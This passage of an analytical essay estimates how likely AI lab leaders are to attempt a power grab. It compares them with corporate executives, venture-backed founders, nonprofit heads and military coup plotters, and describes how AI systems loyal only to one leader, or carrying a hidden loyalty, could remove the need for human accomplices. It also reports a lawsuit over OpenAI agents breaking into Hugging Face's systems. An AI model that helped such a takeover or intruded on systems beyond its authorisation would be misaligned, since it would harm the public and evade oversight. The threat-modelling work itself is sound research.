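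All three men acted abroad. Honduras was so weak that a small hired force could threaten its government, and Geneen offered money to a US government that was already working against Allende. Rhodes had a state charter, a police force and a public office, which makes him as much a politician as a businessman. Each man wanted a government that would suit his business, and in Rhodes's case the British Empire as well, but none wanted to govern the country himself.

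A sceptic can argue from this that company heads attack foreign governments because they feel little loyalty to them and have little to fear from their courts, neither of which would be true at home. Clear domestic cases are hard to find. In 1934 Smedley Butler, a retired Marine general, told Congress that a bond salesman had asked him to lead a march of veterans against President Roosevelt's government on behalf of wealthy backers. Nobody was prosecuted, and historians disagree about how serious the plan was. But the company heads may instead have acted abroad because that was where they had a chance of succeeding, which would fit Forethought's suggestion that people may only consider seizing power once they see an opening. The two explanations have very different implications for an executive whose AI workforce would obey him against his own government, and three cases are too few to decide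 between them.

They also can't give a rate, because nobody has counted the company heads who had a similar chance and did nothing. Many mining, oil, railway and fruit companies operated in fragile states during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Three attempts would be a rate of 10% if 30 of their leaders could have organised a coup, but 0.1% if 3,000 could have. The number of attempts is uncertain too. It falls to two if Geneen's offers don't count, and it would be higher if other plots stayed secret. The public learned about ITT's dealings in Chile because a newspaper columnist obtained its internal papers, and a more careful company might have left no trace.

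### The five tests

Researchers can count this class better than almost any other, because large public companies have to identify their chief executives, and courts and regulators keep records of misconduct. But researchers mostly count cases of misleading investors, so the 10% and 41% figures fail the test of recording the same act. The historical cases come much closer to that act but can't be counted properly.

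The incentives match only in part. According to Beasley and colleagues, the motives the SEC cited most often were meeting earnings targets, hiding a worsening financial position, raising the share price, attracting new finance and increasing executives' pay. Lab leaders face all of these pressures, but none of them is a reason to want control of a government. The restraints match well today. An accounting fraud usually needs help from inside the company, and the SEC's figures imply that it named both the chief executive and the finance chief in about 48% of its cases. In the situation people fear, the match would be bad because loyal AI systems would remove a lab leader's need for such help. Selection is also a weaker match, since boards appoint most chief executives of large firms, whereas most lab leaders founded their companies.

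The biggest problem with this reference class is that few chief executives may ever have had a real chance to seize the US government. None from the 2,757 companies in Dyck and colleagues' comparison is known to have tried. If none did, the rate is probably below about 0.1% per person, but that rate includes people who never had the chance. If only one in a thousand had it, that is about three people. Even if none of the three tried, the share of executives who would take such a chance could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

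## Venture-backed founders and heads of nonprofits

Most lab leaders founded their companies, unlike the hired managers who run most large firms. They usually did so with money from venture capitalists, who invest in young companies hoping that a few will become enormous. OpenAI and Anthropic also say their purpose is to benefit humanity, which makes their leaders resemble heads of nonprofits.

People usually expect opposite things of venture-backed founders and heads of nonprofits. Investors push a founder to grow fast, whereas a charity has no owners and its head is supposed to serve a cause. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei face both pressures. A founder who is used to defying rules might restrain himself for the sake of a mission, or he might decide that the mission exempts him from the rules.

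### Who can overrule the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a reorganisation in October 2025 turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares when the reorganisation closed, compared with Microsoft's 27%, so its control comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake.

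The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to object. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can halt the release of an AI model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission.

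On paper this is a strong check on Altman, but he is one of the Foundation's directors, and nearly all the others also sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. It met that requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, counts two such directors out of eleven. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. An earlier board did dismiss him in 2023, but he returned within days.

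The Foundation also has a financial reason to want the company to prosper. Its equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). A safety decision that lowered the company's value would therefore also reduce what the Foundation could eventually give away.

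In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had worked extensively and transparently to fix the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab had identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the suit also names the Foundation and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, nonprofit control did not prevent conduct around rung three of the ladder,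 evading a regulator.

Anthropic has never been a nonprofit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They have more latitude than OpenAI's directors, who may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all on safety questions.

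The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, is supposed to protect the mission by choosing most of the board, but it elects only three of the seven directors by itself. Other shareholders elect three more, with the co-founders holding 50.1% of the vote. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that the trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on that committee. To replace Amodei, the trustees would therefore probably need the vote of at least one director whom the founders had accepted.

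Any four of the seven founders can direct the group's whole 50.1%, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, so the two Amodeis would need two of the other five. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. A small group of founders thus shares power at Anthropic, whereas power at OpenAI depends on how independent the Foundation's directors are willing to be.

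Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 with the founders' and the trust's special shares in place, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. Amodei now runs one of the world's most valuable listed companies, so "venture-backed founder" describes how he got there better than the constraints he now faces. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but then delayed it. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Boston 25 News, thinks the disclosure that comes with a listing could restrain Anthropic as much as its special structure does.

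These checks all depend on someone outside the leader's circle knowing what is going on. Directors can block the sale of the company or the release of a model because those decisions come to them. But they would have no reason to discuss a secret loyalty in the company's AI unless an employee or an audit had exposed it.

### Are founders selected for breaking rules?

In *Smart and Illicit* (2017), Levine and Rubinstein tested whether people who start companies were unusually badly behaved when young. They used a US survey that has followed 12,686 people since 1979, when they were aged 14 to 22. In 1980 interviewers asked participants about roughly twenty kinds of misconduct, including truancy, shoplifting, drug use and assault, and participants also took an aptitude test. The researchers then looked at what these people did for a living as adults. Because much self-employment is ordinary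 manual work, they counted self-employed people as entrepreneurs only if they had incorporated their businesses.

As teenagers, the future entrepreneurs scored higher on the aptitude test, had more self-esteem and did more illicit things than future employees. The combination of high aptitude and illicit behaviour best predicted both starting an incorporated business and earning well from it.

Most of these entrepreneurs were very different from Altman or Musk, since an incorporated business can be a dental practice or a building firm. Their teenage offences were also mostly minor. In *Rule-breaking, Crime, and Entrepreneurship*, Obschonka and colleagues (2013) used records on about a thousand children from a Swedish city whom researchers had followed into middle age. Men who later started businesses had reported more petty rule-breaking in adolescence than other men, but they had no more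 registered crime.

This kind of selection also changes a base rate surprisingly little. Suppose that 20% of people were teenage rule-breakers and that they became founders at twice the rate of others. A third of founders would then be former rule-breakers. Even if former rule-breakers were ten times as likely as others to seize power if given the chance, founders would be only about 1.4 times as likely to do so as the general population. The effect would be larger if venture capitalists strongly preferred rule-breakers, but the survey can't show whether they do, because it includes hardly anyone they backed.

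### Uber and the rules it thought obsolete

Some investors have backed companies that planned to defy the law. Pollman and Barry (2017) call this *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, a line of business in which "changing the law is a significant part of the business plan". Their examples include Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy-sports company DraftKings. Such companies start operating where the law is unclear or against them, grow until a ban would anger too many people, and then get their customers to lobby for them. Pollman and Barry argue that the approach works best for well-funded start-ups with mass appeal, especially against state and local rules.

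Uber followed this sequence closely. It began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010 under the name UberCab, and within months city and state regulators ordered it to stop operating without a licence. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2013 California created a new licence category for ride-hailing companies. Two years later New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on the growth of Uber's fleet, and the company added an app feature showing customers the long waits it predicted under his plan. The city shelved the cap within weeks but imposed one in 2018.

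People who admire founders can reasonably defend this rule-breaking. Taxi licensing protected existing operators at passengers' expense, Uber defied it openly, and lawmakers in many places eventually agreed that the rules needed to change. On this account, investors select founders who are willing to defy obsolete rules, and that willingness is no evidence that they would defy a constitution.

Uber's other conduct is harder to explain as a violation of obsolete taxi rules. In March 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that the company had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials trying to catch its drivers and show them fake cars in the app. Uber said the tool protected drivers from people who broke its terms of service, including opponents who colluded with officials on stings, but it soon banned using the tool against regulators. The company had also paid $100,000 to hackers who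 stole data on 57 million users and drivers in 2016, and it hid the theft for a year. A jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal inquiry by hiding the theft from investigators, and he lost his appeal.

The defence of founders also depends on which rules they consider obsolete. A lab leader who thought elected governments too slow to manage advanced AI could regard them much as Uber regarded taxi commissions. That would be a far more extreme judgement, and nothing in Uber's history shows that people who dismiss taxi commissions are likely to go on to dismiss elected governments. Uber wanted a legal market, and after getting one it mostly used lawful politics. In 2020, Uber and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure to keep their drivers classed as contractors, and voters approved it.

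Honduras Próspera, a venture-backed company, runs a zone on the island of Roatán under a 2013 law that let private organisers write many of the local rules. The Honduran congress repealed the law in 2022 and the country's Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024, while the company sought nearly $11 billion from Honduras in arbitration. The case shows that some founders and investors want to govern people as well as run companies. It was not a power grab, because the founders obtained their powers openly under a law then in force.

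Uber also shows how investors can restrain a founder. Travis Kalanick, its founder and chief executive, had great voting power, yet he resigned in June 2017 after several large investors demanded it. They could pressure him because the company needed money and its employees and customers could leave. A leader with a self-sufficient AI workforce would be less exposed to that pressure, even with fewer votes than Kalanick.

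### Fraud at start-ups

In two of the best-known start-up fraud cases, juries convicted Elizabeth Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos, and Sam Bankman-Fried in 2023 of stealing from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Both cases involved enormous sums, and both founders denied intending to defraud anyone. Nobody has a good estimate of how common fraud is among founders, so these cases don't show that founders are especially prone to it.

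Researchers struggle to count either the frauds or the companies. Private companies do not have to publish audited accounts, so there are few public statements to check. An investor who discovers a fraud may prefer to write off the money quietly, because a lawsuit would expose their bad judgement and put off other founders. Most start-ups fail, and a company that lied about its sales before closing can look much like one whose product nobody wanted. *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2020) argued that law enforcement had paid too little attention to fraud at such companies, which would also reduce the number of known cases.

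The number of companies to divide by is equally uncertain. If 20 serious frauds had come to light, that would be 2% of 1,000 start-ups worth over a billion dollars each, but 0.04% of 50,000 companies with any venture funding. No event like the collapse of Arthur Andersen has exposed hidden fraud across start-ups. Booms and crashes expose some cases, but they also change how many companies exist and how desperate their founders are.

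Even a good estimate would mostly cover lies told to raise money, so it would have the same limitation as the fraud figures for large firms.

### Money missing from charities

One kind of misconduct is better documented at charities. Since 2008, nonprofits filing the full US tax return, Form 990, have had to state whether they learned during the year of a significant diversion of their assets, meaning theft or unauthorised use. A diversion is significant if it exceeds the smallest of $250,000, 5% of the organisation's annual receipts, and 5% of its total assets.

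In 2013 the *Washington Post* found more than 1,000 nonprofits that had reported such a diversion since the question was introduced. If about a quarter of a million organisations filed the full return, that is about 0.4% over some four years, or roughly 0.1% a year. This is a hundredth of the 10% a year that Dyck and colleagues estimated for securities fraud at large companies, but the gap is not a reliable measure of relative honesty, because the charity figure includes only thefts that an organisation discovered and admitted to, with no correction for the rest.

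Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2017), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, used these disclosures to study which charities lose money this way. They found diversions less likely at charities that had audits, that were monitored by lenders or government grant-makers, and that kept management in-house. This is a correlation, and careful organisations may be more likely both to hire auditors and to prevent theft. But it suggests that outsiders with a reason to check the books help prevent diversions even where everyone shares a cause.

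The findings have only limited relevance to lab leaders. In a typical diversion of assets, an employee steals from the charity, and its head is one of the victims. The fear about OpenAI and Anthropic is that their heads would use the organisation and its resources against people outside it, which the head of a charity could also do while its accounts were in perfect order.

### Does a mission license misconduct?

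A mission might also make its leader behave worse. Psychologists call it moral licensing when doing something good makes a person feel entitled to do something bad. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) had students write a story about themselves using flattering words such as "generous", neutral words, or unflattering words such as "selfish", then invited them to give to charity. Those who had used flattering words offered $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 in the neutral group and $5.30 in the unflattering group.

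Blanken and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated the work with samples of 105, 150 and 940 people, all larger than the original, and found no licensing effect in any of them. Another famous experiment had found that people cheated more after buying environmentally friendly products. Urban and colleagues (2019), in *Green Consumption Does Not Make People Cheat*, also tried three times to reproduce that effect and did not find it.

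Licensing looks more robust when one averages many studies. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. This means that a person who has just done something good has about a 59% chance of behaving worse than a randomly chosen person who hasn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But journals tend to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this with two methods. One reduced the effect to about 0.18, which lowers the 59% to 55%, and the other left no effect.

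The most relevant experiment concerns an employer's mission. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired well over a thousand online workers for a short transcription job and told some of them that the employer would give money to charity. This raised the number who cheated by about a fifth. Real paid work is better evidence than a story-writing exercise, though cheating on a small online job is very different from anything on the ladder of conduct. In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) found that large US companies with a good record of social responsibility tended to behave less responsibly afterwards, particularly if their chief executives made a show of their own morality. The study covered only 49 companies, and a firm with an unusually good record is more likely to get worse by chance.

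These studies also don't cover much of what people fear about a leader with a mission. A person who uses moral credit knows that the second act is wrong but feels he has earned it, whereas a leader who seized power to save humanity would think the act itself was right. There is some small-scale evidence for this kind of justification. In Wiltermuth's *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split* (2011), people were more willing to cheat when someone else shared the gains. Sarah Kreps, the director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really believe they are working for the good of humanity, and might not ask the right questions about what public benefit means.

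A mission can also restrain an organisation, partly by attracting honest people. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort and colleagues (2019) asked Danish students to report the results of private dice rolls that earned them money, then compared the reports with what chance would produce. Students who wanted to work in public service cheated less than those who preferred the private sector. But in a similar test in India, described in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) found that students who cheated were more likely to want government jobs. A likely explanation is that public jobs in Denmark offer few chances to make money corruptly, while some in India offer many.

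By that reasoning, a mission attracts honest people when serving it requires sacrifice. Joining a small AI nonprofit in 2015 was more like the Danish case than leading a trillion-dollar company is today. The mission is therefore better evidence about the founders' original motives than about the people who will want to succeed them. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens any financial motive for misconduct but not the attraction of power.

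On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and not to bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That resolve would be a valuable restraint if investors or officials wanted an unsafe system released. But if an elected government lawfully asked the company to give up some of its power, the same resolve could remove a restraint on the company. Nothing in the statement suggests that he had such a refusal in mind.

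### How the two classes do on the five tests

Neither class has a usable record of attempts to seize a state. No venture-backed founder is known to have tried, but at least one head of a mission-driven organisation has. Shoko Asahara led Aum Shinrikyo, which Tokyo's government recognised as a religious corporation in 1989. After the group's candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election, its chemists made the nerve agent sarin, and in 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Prosecutors said Asahara meant to overthrow the government and rule Japan. Turkey's government blames the failed coup of 2016 on the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who inspired an international network of schools and charities. Gülen denied any part in it until his death in 2024.

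Asahara's case shows that a leader can use a mission to justify mass violence, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. The United States alone has more than a million registered charities, so one or two attempts worldwide to take over a state would be a rate close to zero. But almost all of those charities run things like food banks, schools and churches, and their heads had no opportunity to make such an attempt. Start-up founders had hardly more opportunity, so the scarcity of attempts in both groups is not very reassuring.

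Founders resemble lab leaders more closely in their incentives than nonprofit heads do. Like lab leaders, they often hold large stakes and strong voting rights in companies that could make them extremely rich, and they rely on employees and investors who can leave. The head of an ordinary charity has no shares and little power over anyone outside it. But nonprofit boards can be weak monitors because they have no owners to answer to, and the same problem applies to the OpenAI Foundation.

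Venture-backed founders resemble lab leaders most in how they were selected, because most lab leaders are themselves venture-backed founders, chosen by the same sort of investors. But lab leaders are a small, extreme group among founders, and they may differ from the rest in ambition or luck. Researchers can count charities and their reported thefts fairly easily. They can also list funded start-ups, but they have no reliable count of misconduct among them.

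A forecaster could reasonably rate founders as slightly more willing to seize power than hired chief executives, because of their early rule-breaking and their history of treating some laws as negotiable. The evidence does not support a large increase, and it does not establish a baseline rate. It is unclear whether an organization's mission should raise or lower the estimate. Experiments on moral licensing suggest a small effect at most, and experiments on who chooses public service have mixed results.

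## Holders of new military technology

The best argument for comparing lab leaders with holders of military force is that the latter controlled something that could overpower a government, while almost none of the executives, founders and charity heads considered so far did. Forethought suggests that the head of a leading AI company could have its systems design autonomous weapons without human engineers who might raise the alarm, or hack into robots that an army had already deployed. Such a leader might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other units from stepping in.

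The closest precedent for the technology is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. A forecaster can't estimate a rate from one episode, and so has to turn to military officers, who have tried to overthrow governments hundreds of times, though mostly with ordinary weapons.

### The atomic monopoly

Major General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the atomic bomb. In July 1945 he drafted an order that let American air forces drop more atomic bombs on Japan as they became ready, so the attack on Nagasaki did not need a separate decision from President Harry Truman. The day after the attack, Truman ordered that nobody use another without his express permission.

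Congress soon took the weapon away from the army. In July 1946 it put atomic energy under a commission headed by five civilians, as the University of Groningen's *The Atomic Age* describes. The Atomic Energy Commission had custody of the bombs from the start of 1947, and the air force had the planes. When the armed services asked for custody in 1948, Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. Even a disloyal custodian would have struggled to use the weapon alone. The country had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, all stored in parts, and a trained team took around two days to assemble one.

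Most of the scientists who tried to influence how the bomb was used relied on persuasion. In June 1945 a group in Chicago led by James Franck proposed demonstrating it to the world before any attack on a city, but a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures for a petition to Truman, but Groves held it up and Truman apparently never saw it. Scientists had more success after the war, when they lobbied Congress for civilian control. A few acted on their own, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who passed secrets of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Hall later said he had feared what an American monopoly might lead to. Their spying changed the balance of world power, secretly and illegally, but they weren't seeking power for themselves.

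Several officials wanted the United States to be ready to attack first. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic America would destroy the capacity of any country outside its alliances that began making atomic weapons. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a classified memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised that the country must be prepared to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, agreed that Truman should consider this advice. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him and acknowledged in a covering letter that the decision was political and his to make.

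General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, taught that destroying Soviet air power first would be a defensive act. He had been lecturing along these lines since 1947, during the American atomic monopoly, but he and the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, went public only after it ended. In 1950 Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterward, Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force relieved him of his post. Truman rejected preventive war in his memoirs.

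The United States refrained from attacking the Soviet Union only partly out of principle. Gentile emphasises the American ideal of never striking the first blow, but the military prospects were also poor. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and might make the population more determined to fight. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe. Truman therefore never had to choose between restraint and an easy victory, a choice that a decisive lead in AI might offer.

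Presidents after Truman inherited habits of nuclear restraint. *Containing the Atom* traces these habits to a way of thinking, typified by the presidential adviser Paul Nitze, that became a tradition of non-use over many decisions. Like Truman, the first person with a decisive AI system would have no such tradition to follow.

### Dominating other states and seizing one's own

The United States could conceivably have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate other countries, and Groves or a member of the Atomic Energy Commission could conceivably have used the bomb to take over the United States. The years from 1945 to 1949 are much better evidence about the domination of other countries than about a coup.

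The evidence about domination is modestly reassuring. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle 2026) describes the United States as then the undisputed world power, and its leaders knew that their advantage would not last. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman expected great geopolitical benefits from the American nuclear monopoly, but Stalin responded to the bombing of Japan with hostility. Truman still did not start a war to keep the monopoly. But this is a single case, and he had already approved atomic bombings of cities, so his restraint did not come from a general refusal to use the bomb.

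The lack of an atomic coup is much less informative, because nobody had much opportunity to stage one. An atomic bomb can destroy a capital, but it can't arrest legislators, guard a radio station or collect taxes. Groves would have needed thousands of soldiers for that, and they took orders from the president. Robots that could patrol streets and run government offices would be far more useful to a usurper. The good behaviour of the bomb's custodians therefore hardly lowers the estimate of how often a lab leader with such robots would attempt a coup.

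The AI Futures Project uses "dictator" to mean someone who controls all or most of the world. To become one, a lab leader might have to take over his own country and then dominate the others. Forethought thinks a successful coup in the country leading in AI could make such domination possible. Truman's conduct is evidence of what an accountable president does with a large military advantage. Someone who had just overthrown his own government would have shown that he was willing to seize power by force, so it would be a mistake to assume he would be as restrained as Truman.

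### How often officers attempt coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts illegal and visible attempts by soldiers or other elites within the state to remove a country's leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper lists 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, about half, succeeded. It excludes self-coups, in which a leader already in office takes power unlawfully.

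*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024) uses newer versions of the same data and counts 491 coups up to September 2023, with about the same success rate. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists later military takeovers in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and an attempt in Benin. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added an August 2026 attempt in Niger, which failed, according to Black Agenda Report's *Niger Thwarts Attempted Coup Amid Ongoing Threats* (2026). Those four would bring the total to about 495, though Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions to their data.

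Coups have become less frequent since the 1960s, when the world averaged 12 a year. Cebotari and colleagues report an average of three a year in the 2010s, followed by 15 coups between 2020 and 2023, all but one in sub-Saharan Africa. GZERO Media's *Coups ain't what they used to be* attributes part of the decline to the end of the Cold War, after which the superpowers had less interest in backing military takeovers.

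To turn these counts into a rate, a forecaster needs to know how many chances there were. Aya and Tucker (2026), in *Political Fragility*, covered 213 countries from 1970 to 2023 and found 251 country-years (one country in one year) with at least one coup. Over 54 years, 213 countries make 11,502 country-years, so about 2.2% of them had a coup. The true figure is slightly higher, because some countries did not exist for the whole period.

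The rate per officer is much lower and depends on how many officers in each country could have led a coup. If five could have, the country's rate of 2.2% a year becomes about 0.4% a year for each of them, or roughly 4% over ten years in post. If fifty could have, it becomes about 0.04% a year, or roughly 0.4% over ten years. The number of potential leaders is hard to estimate because they are not all generals. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) examined 474 coups and found that senior officers were the largest group of leaders, but middle-ranking and junior soldiers led a substantial share.

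Coups are rarest in rich democracies. Cebotari and colleagues put the average probability of at least one coup at 28% for countries in the poorest fifth by income and under 5% for those in the richest fifth. These are unlikely to be yearly figures, since 28% a year in the poorest fifth would by itself push the world average above 5%, but the first is more than five times the second. About 92% of coups took place under autocracies, partly because autocracies were common for much of the period. If two-thirds of all country-years were autocratic, the yearly rate in autocracies would still be almost six times the rate in democracies.

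Coup attempts in democracies also seem to fail more often. The rounded percentages that Cebotari and colleagues report imply about 40 attempts, of which fewer than ten succeeded. *Debate* (2022), an article in the *Journal of Democracy* on why democracies survive, likewise finds from a century of evidence that economic development protects multiparty government. Democracies also face the threat of a takeover by the sitting leader. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) finds that this risk and the risk of a military coup change differently as a democracy ages.

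Powell and Thyne's data contain no coup attempt in the United States, where most of the lab leaders work. This does not show that American generals, and by analogy American lab leaders, have almost no wish to seize power, because some generals may have wanted to and known that their troops would refuse.

### Why an officer needs followers

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. France was preparing a nuclear test in the Algerian Sahara at the time, and it exploded the device during the revolt. Historians disagree about whether the government brought the test forward to keep the bomb away from the generals. The generals needed soldiers more than they needed a bomb, and de Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops not to obey them. Conscripts listened on transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the revolt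 collapsed within days.

Civilian plotters also need support throughout the military. Powell and Thyne cite Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, whose 1962 coup attempt failed because he could not win it.

A plotter has to recruit people before he acts, and any of them may report him. If he needs ten colleagues, and each independently has an 80% chance of joining and keeping the secret, the chance that all ten do so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A sensible officer with those odds will usually do nothing, however much he wants power. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition than Powell and Thyne, lists 281 conspiracies since 1945 separately from 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts. The real number of plots must be higher, since nobody can count those abandoned in secret. Governments also invent plots to justify repression, which is one reason Powell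 and Thyne exclude conspiracies.

An officer planning a coup has to recruit colleagues, but a lab leader whose AI systems obeyed only him would not. The rate of coup attempts among officers would therefore be too low an estimate for such a lab leader, even if he were no more ambitious than they are. This matters most in rich democracies, where officers have powerful weapons but little chance of persuading anyone to use them against the government.

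Followers can also push a leader into a coup. Officers often act for a faction angry about pay, promotions or a badly run war. In Sierra Leone in 1997, rebellious soldiers released Major Johnny Paul Koroma from prison and made him head of state. A lab leader with obedient machines would have nobody pushing him, so some of the motives behind military coups would not apply. Removing the need for followers probably still raises the overall risk, because anyone who does want power becomes much more likely to succeed.

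### Wagner and Starlink

Soldiers and officials hold their power on behalf of a state. Yevgeny Prigozhin and Elon Musk are more like lab leaders because each ran a private organisation that an army came to depend on.

Prigozhin ran the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company that fought in Ukraine. On 23 June 2023 he accused Russia's defence ministry of attacking his camps, and by the next morning his men had taken over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don. A column then drove towards Moscow, and his men shot down several Russian aircraft, killing their crews. He turned back that evening under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko. Two months later he died in a plane crash.

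Prigozhin's aim is disputed. President Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason. Prigozhin said he was protesting against the defence minister, the army's chief of staff, and an order that would have put his fighters under ministry contracts. He denied trying to overthrow Putin, and may have hoped that Putin would side with him. American officials suspected that someone had brought down his plane deliberately, but the Kremlin denied ordering it.

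Even on his own account, Prigozhin used force against his state to change who ran its army, which is close to a power grab, though perhaps short of one. Thousands of armed men followed him rather than the ministry, but no significant part of the regular army joined him. Wagner also depended on the state for money and weapons. Putin said afterwards that the government had paid its fighters about 86 billion roubles in the previous year. A lab leader who relied on government data centres or contracts would have a similar weakness, but one with his own computing power and robots would not.

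Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that it switched on in Ukraine days after Russia's invasion in February 2022. The Ukrainian army soon relied on it for communications and for directing drones. Later that year Ukraine sent naval drones to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea, but the drones lacked the Starlink coverage they needed. Musk has confirmed that he refused an emergency request to switch on coverage there.

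Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off working Starlink coverage near Crimea. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that agreeing to a request to activate it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. Musk also said that he would have activated it if the American president had ordered him to. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Musk had ordered a separate shutdown during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate.

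This was not a power grab, because a company may decide where to offer its service and Musk did not try to govern anyone. But the episode shows that a private person can gain a say over a foreign army's operations without seeking a war or holding office. If Musk would have obeyed a presidential order, as he said, he accepted that an elected government had the final say on this question. That is relevant evidence about one person, though agreeing to provide coverage would have been a much smaller concession than giving up control of a decisive AI system.

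As with the company heads who moved against foreign governments, we can't calculate a rate from these two men, because nobody has counted the heads of mercenary companies, satellite networks and arms manufacturers who did nothing similar. Coup data don't provide one either, because Powell and Thyne count only plotters from within the state and exclude mercenaries.

### The five tests

Military officers are a good reference class by the criteria that the business classes failed. A coup is an attempt to take over a state, which is the same act being considered for lab leaders. Some officers had a real chance to carry one out, and political scientists have counted the attempts. Officers who had a chance and did nothing are harder to count, so the rate per officer could be 0.04% or 0.4% a year.

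Officers' incentives and restraints are a much worse match. Like presidential guard commanders, officers need followers and risk execution, so their coup rate should be too low for a lab leader with loyal AI. But coups are frequent in poor autocracies, which should make the rate too high for a lab leader in a rich democracy. Cebotari and colleagues found that about 80% of the countries with any coup had more than one, which suggests that the country matters at least as much as the character of its officers. Officers are also selected differently, since armies promote people who have followed orders for decades, while founders have mostly given orders.

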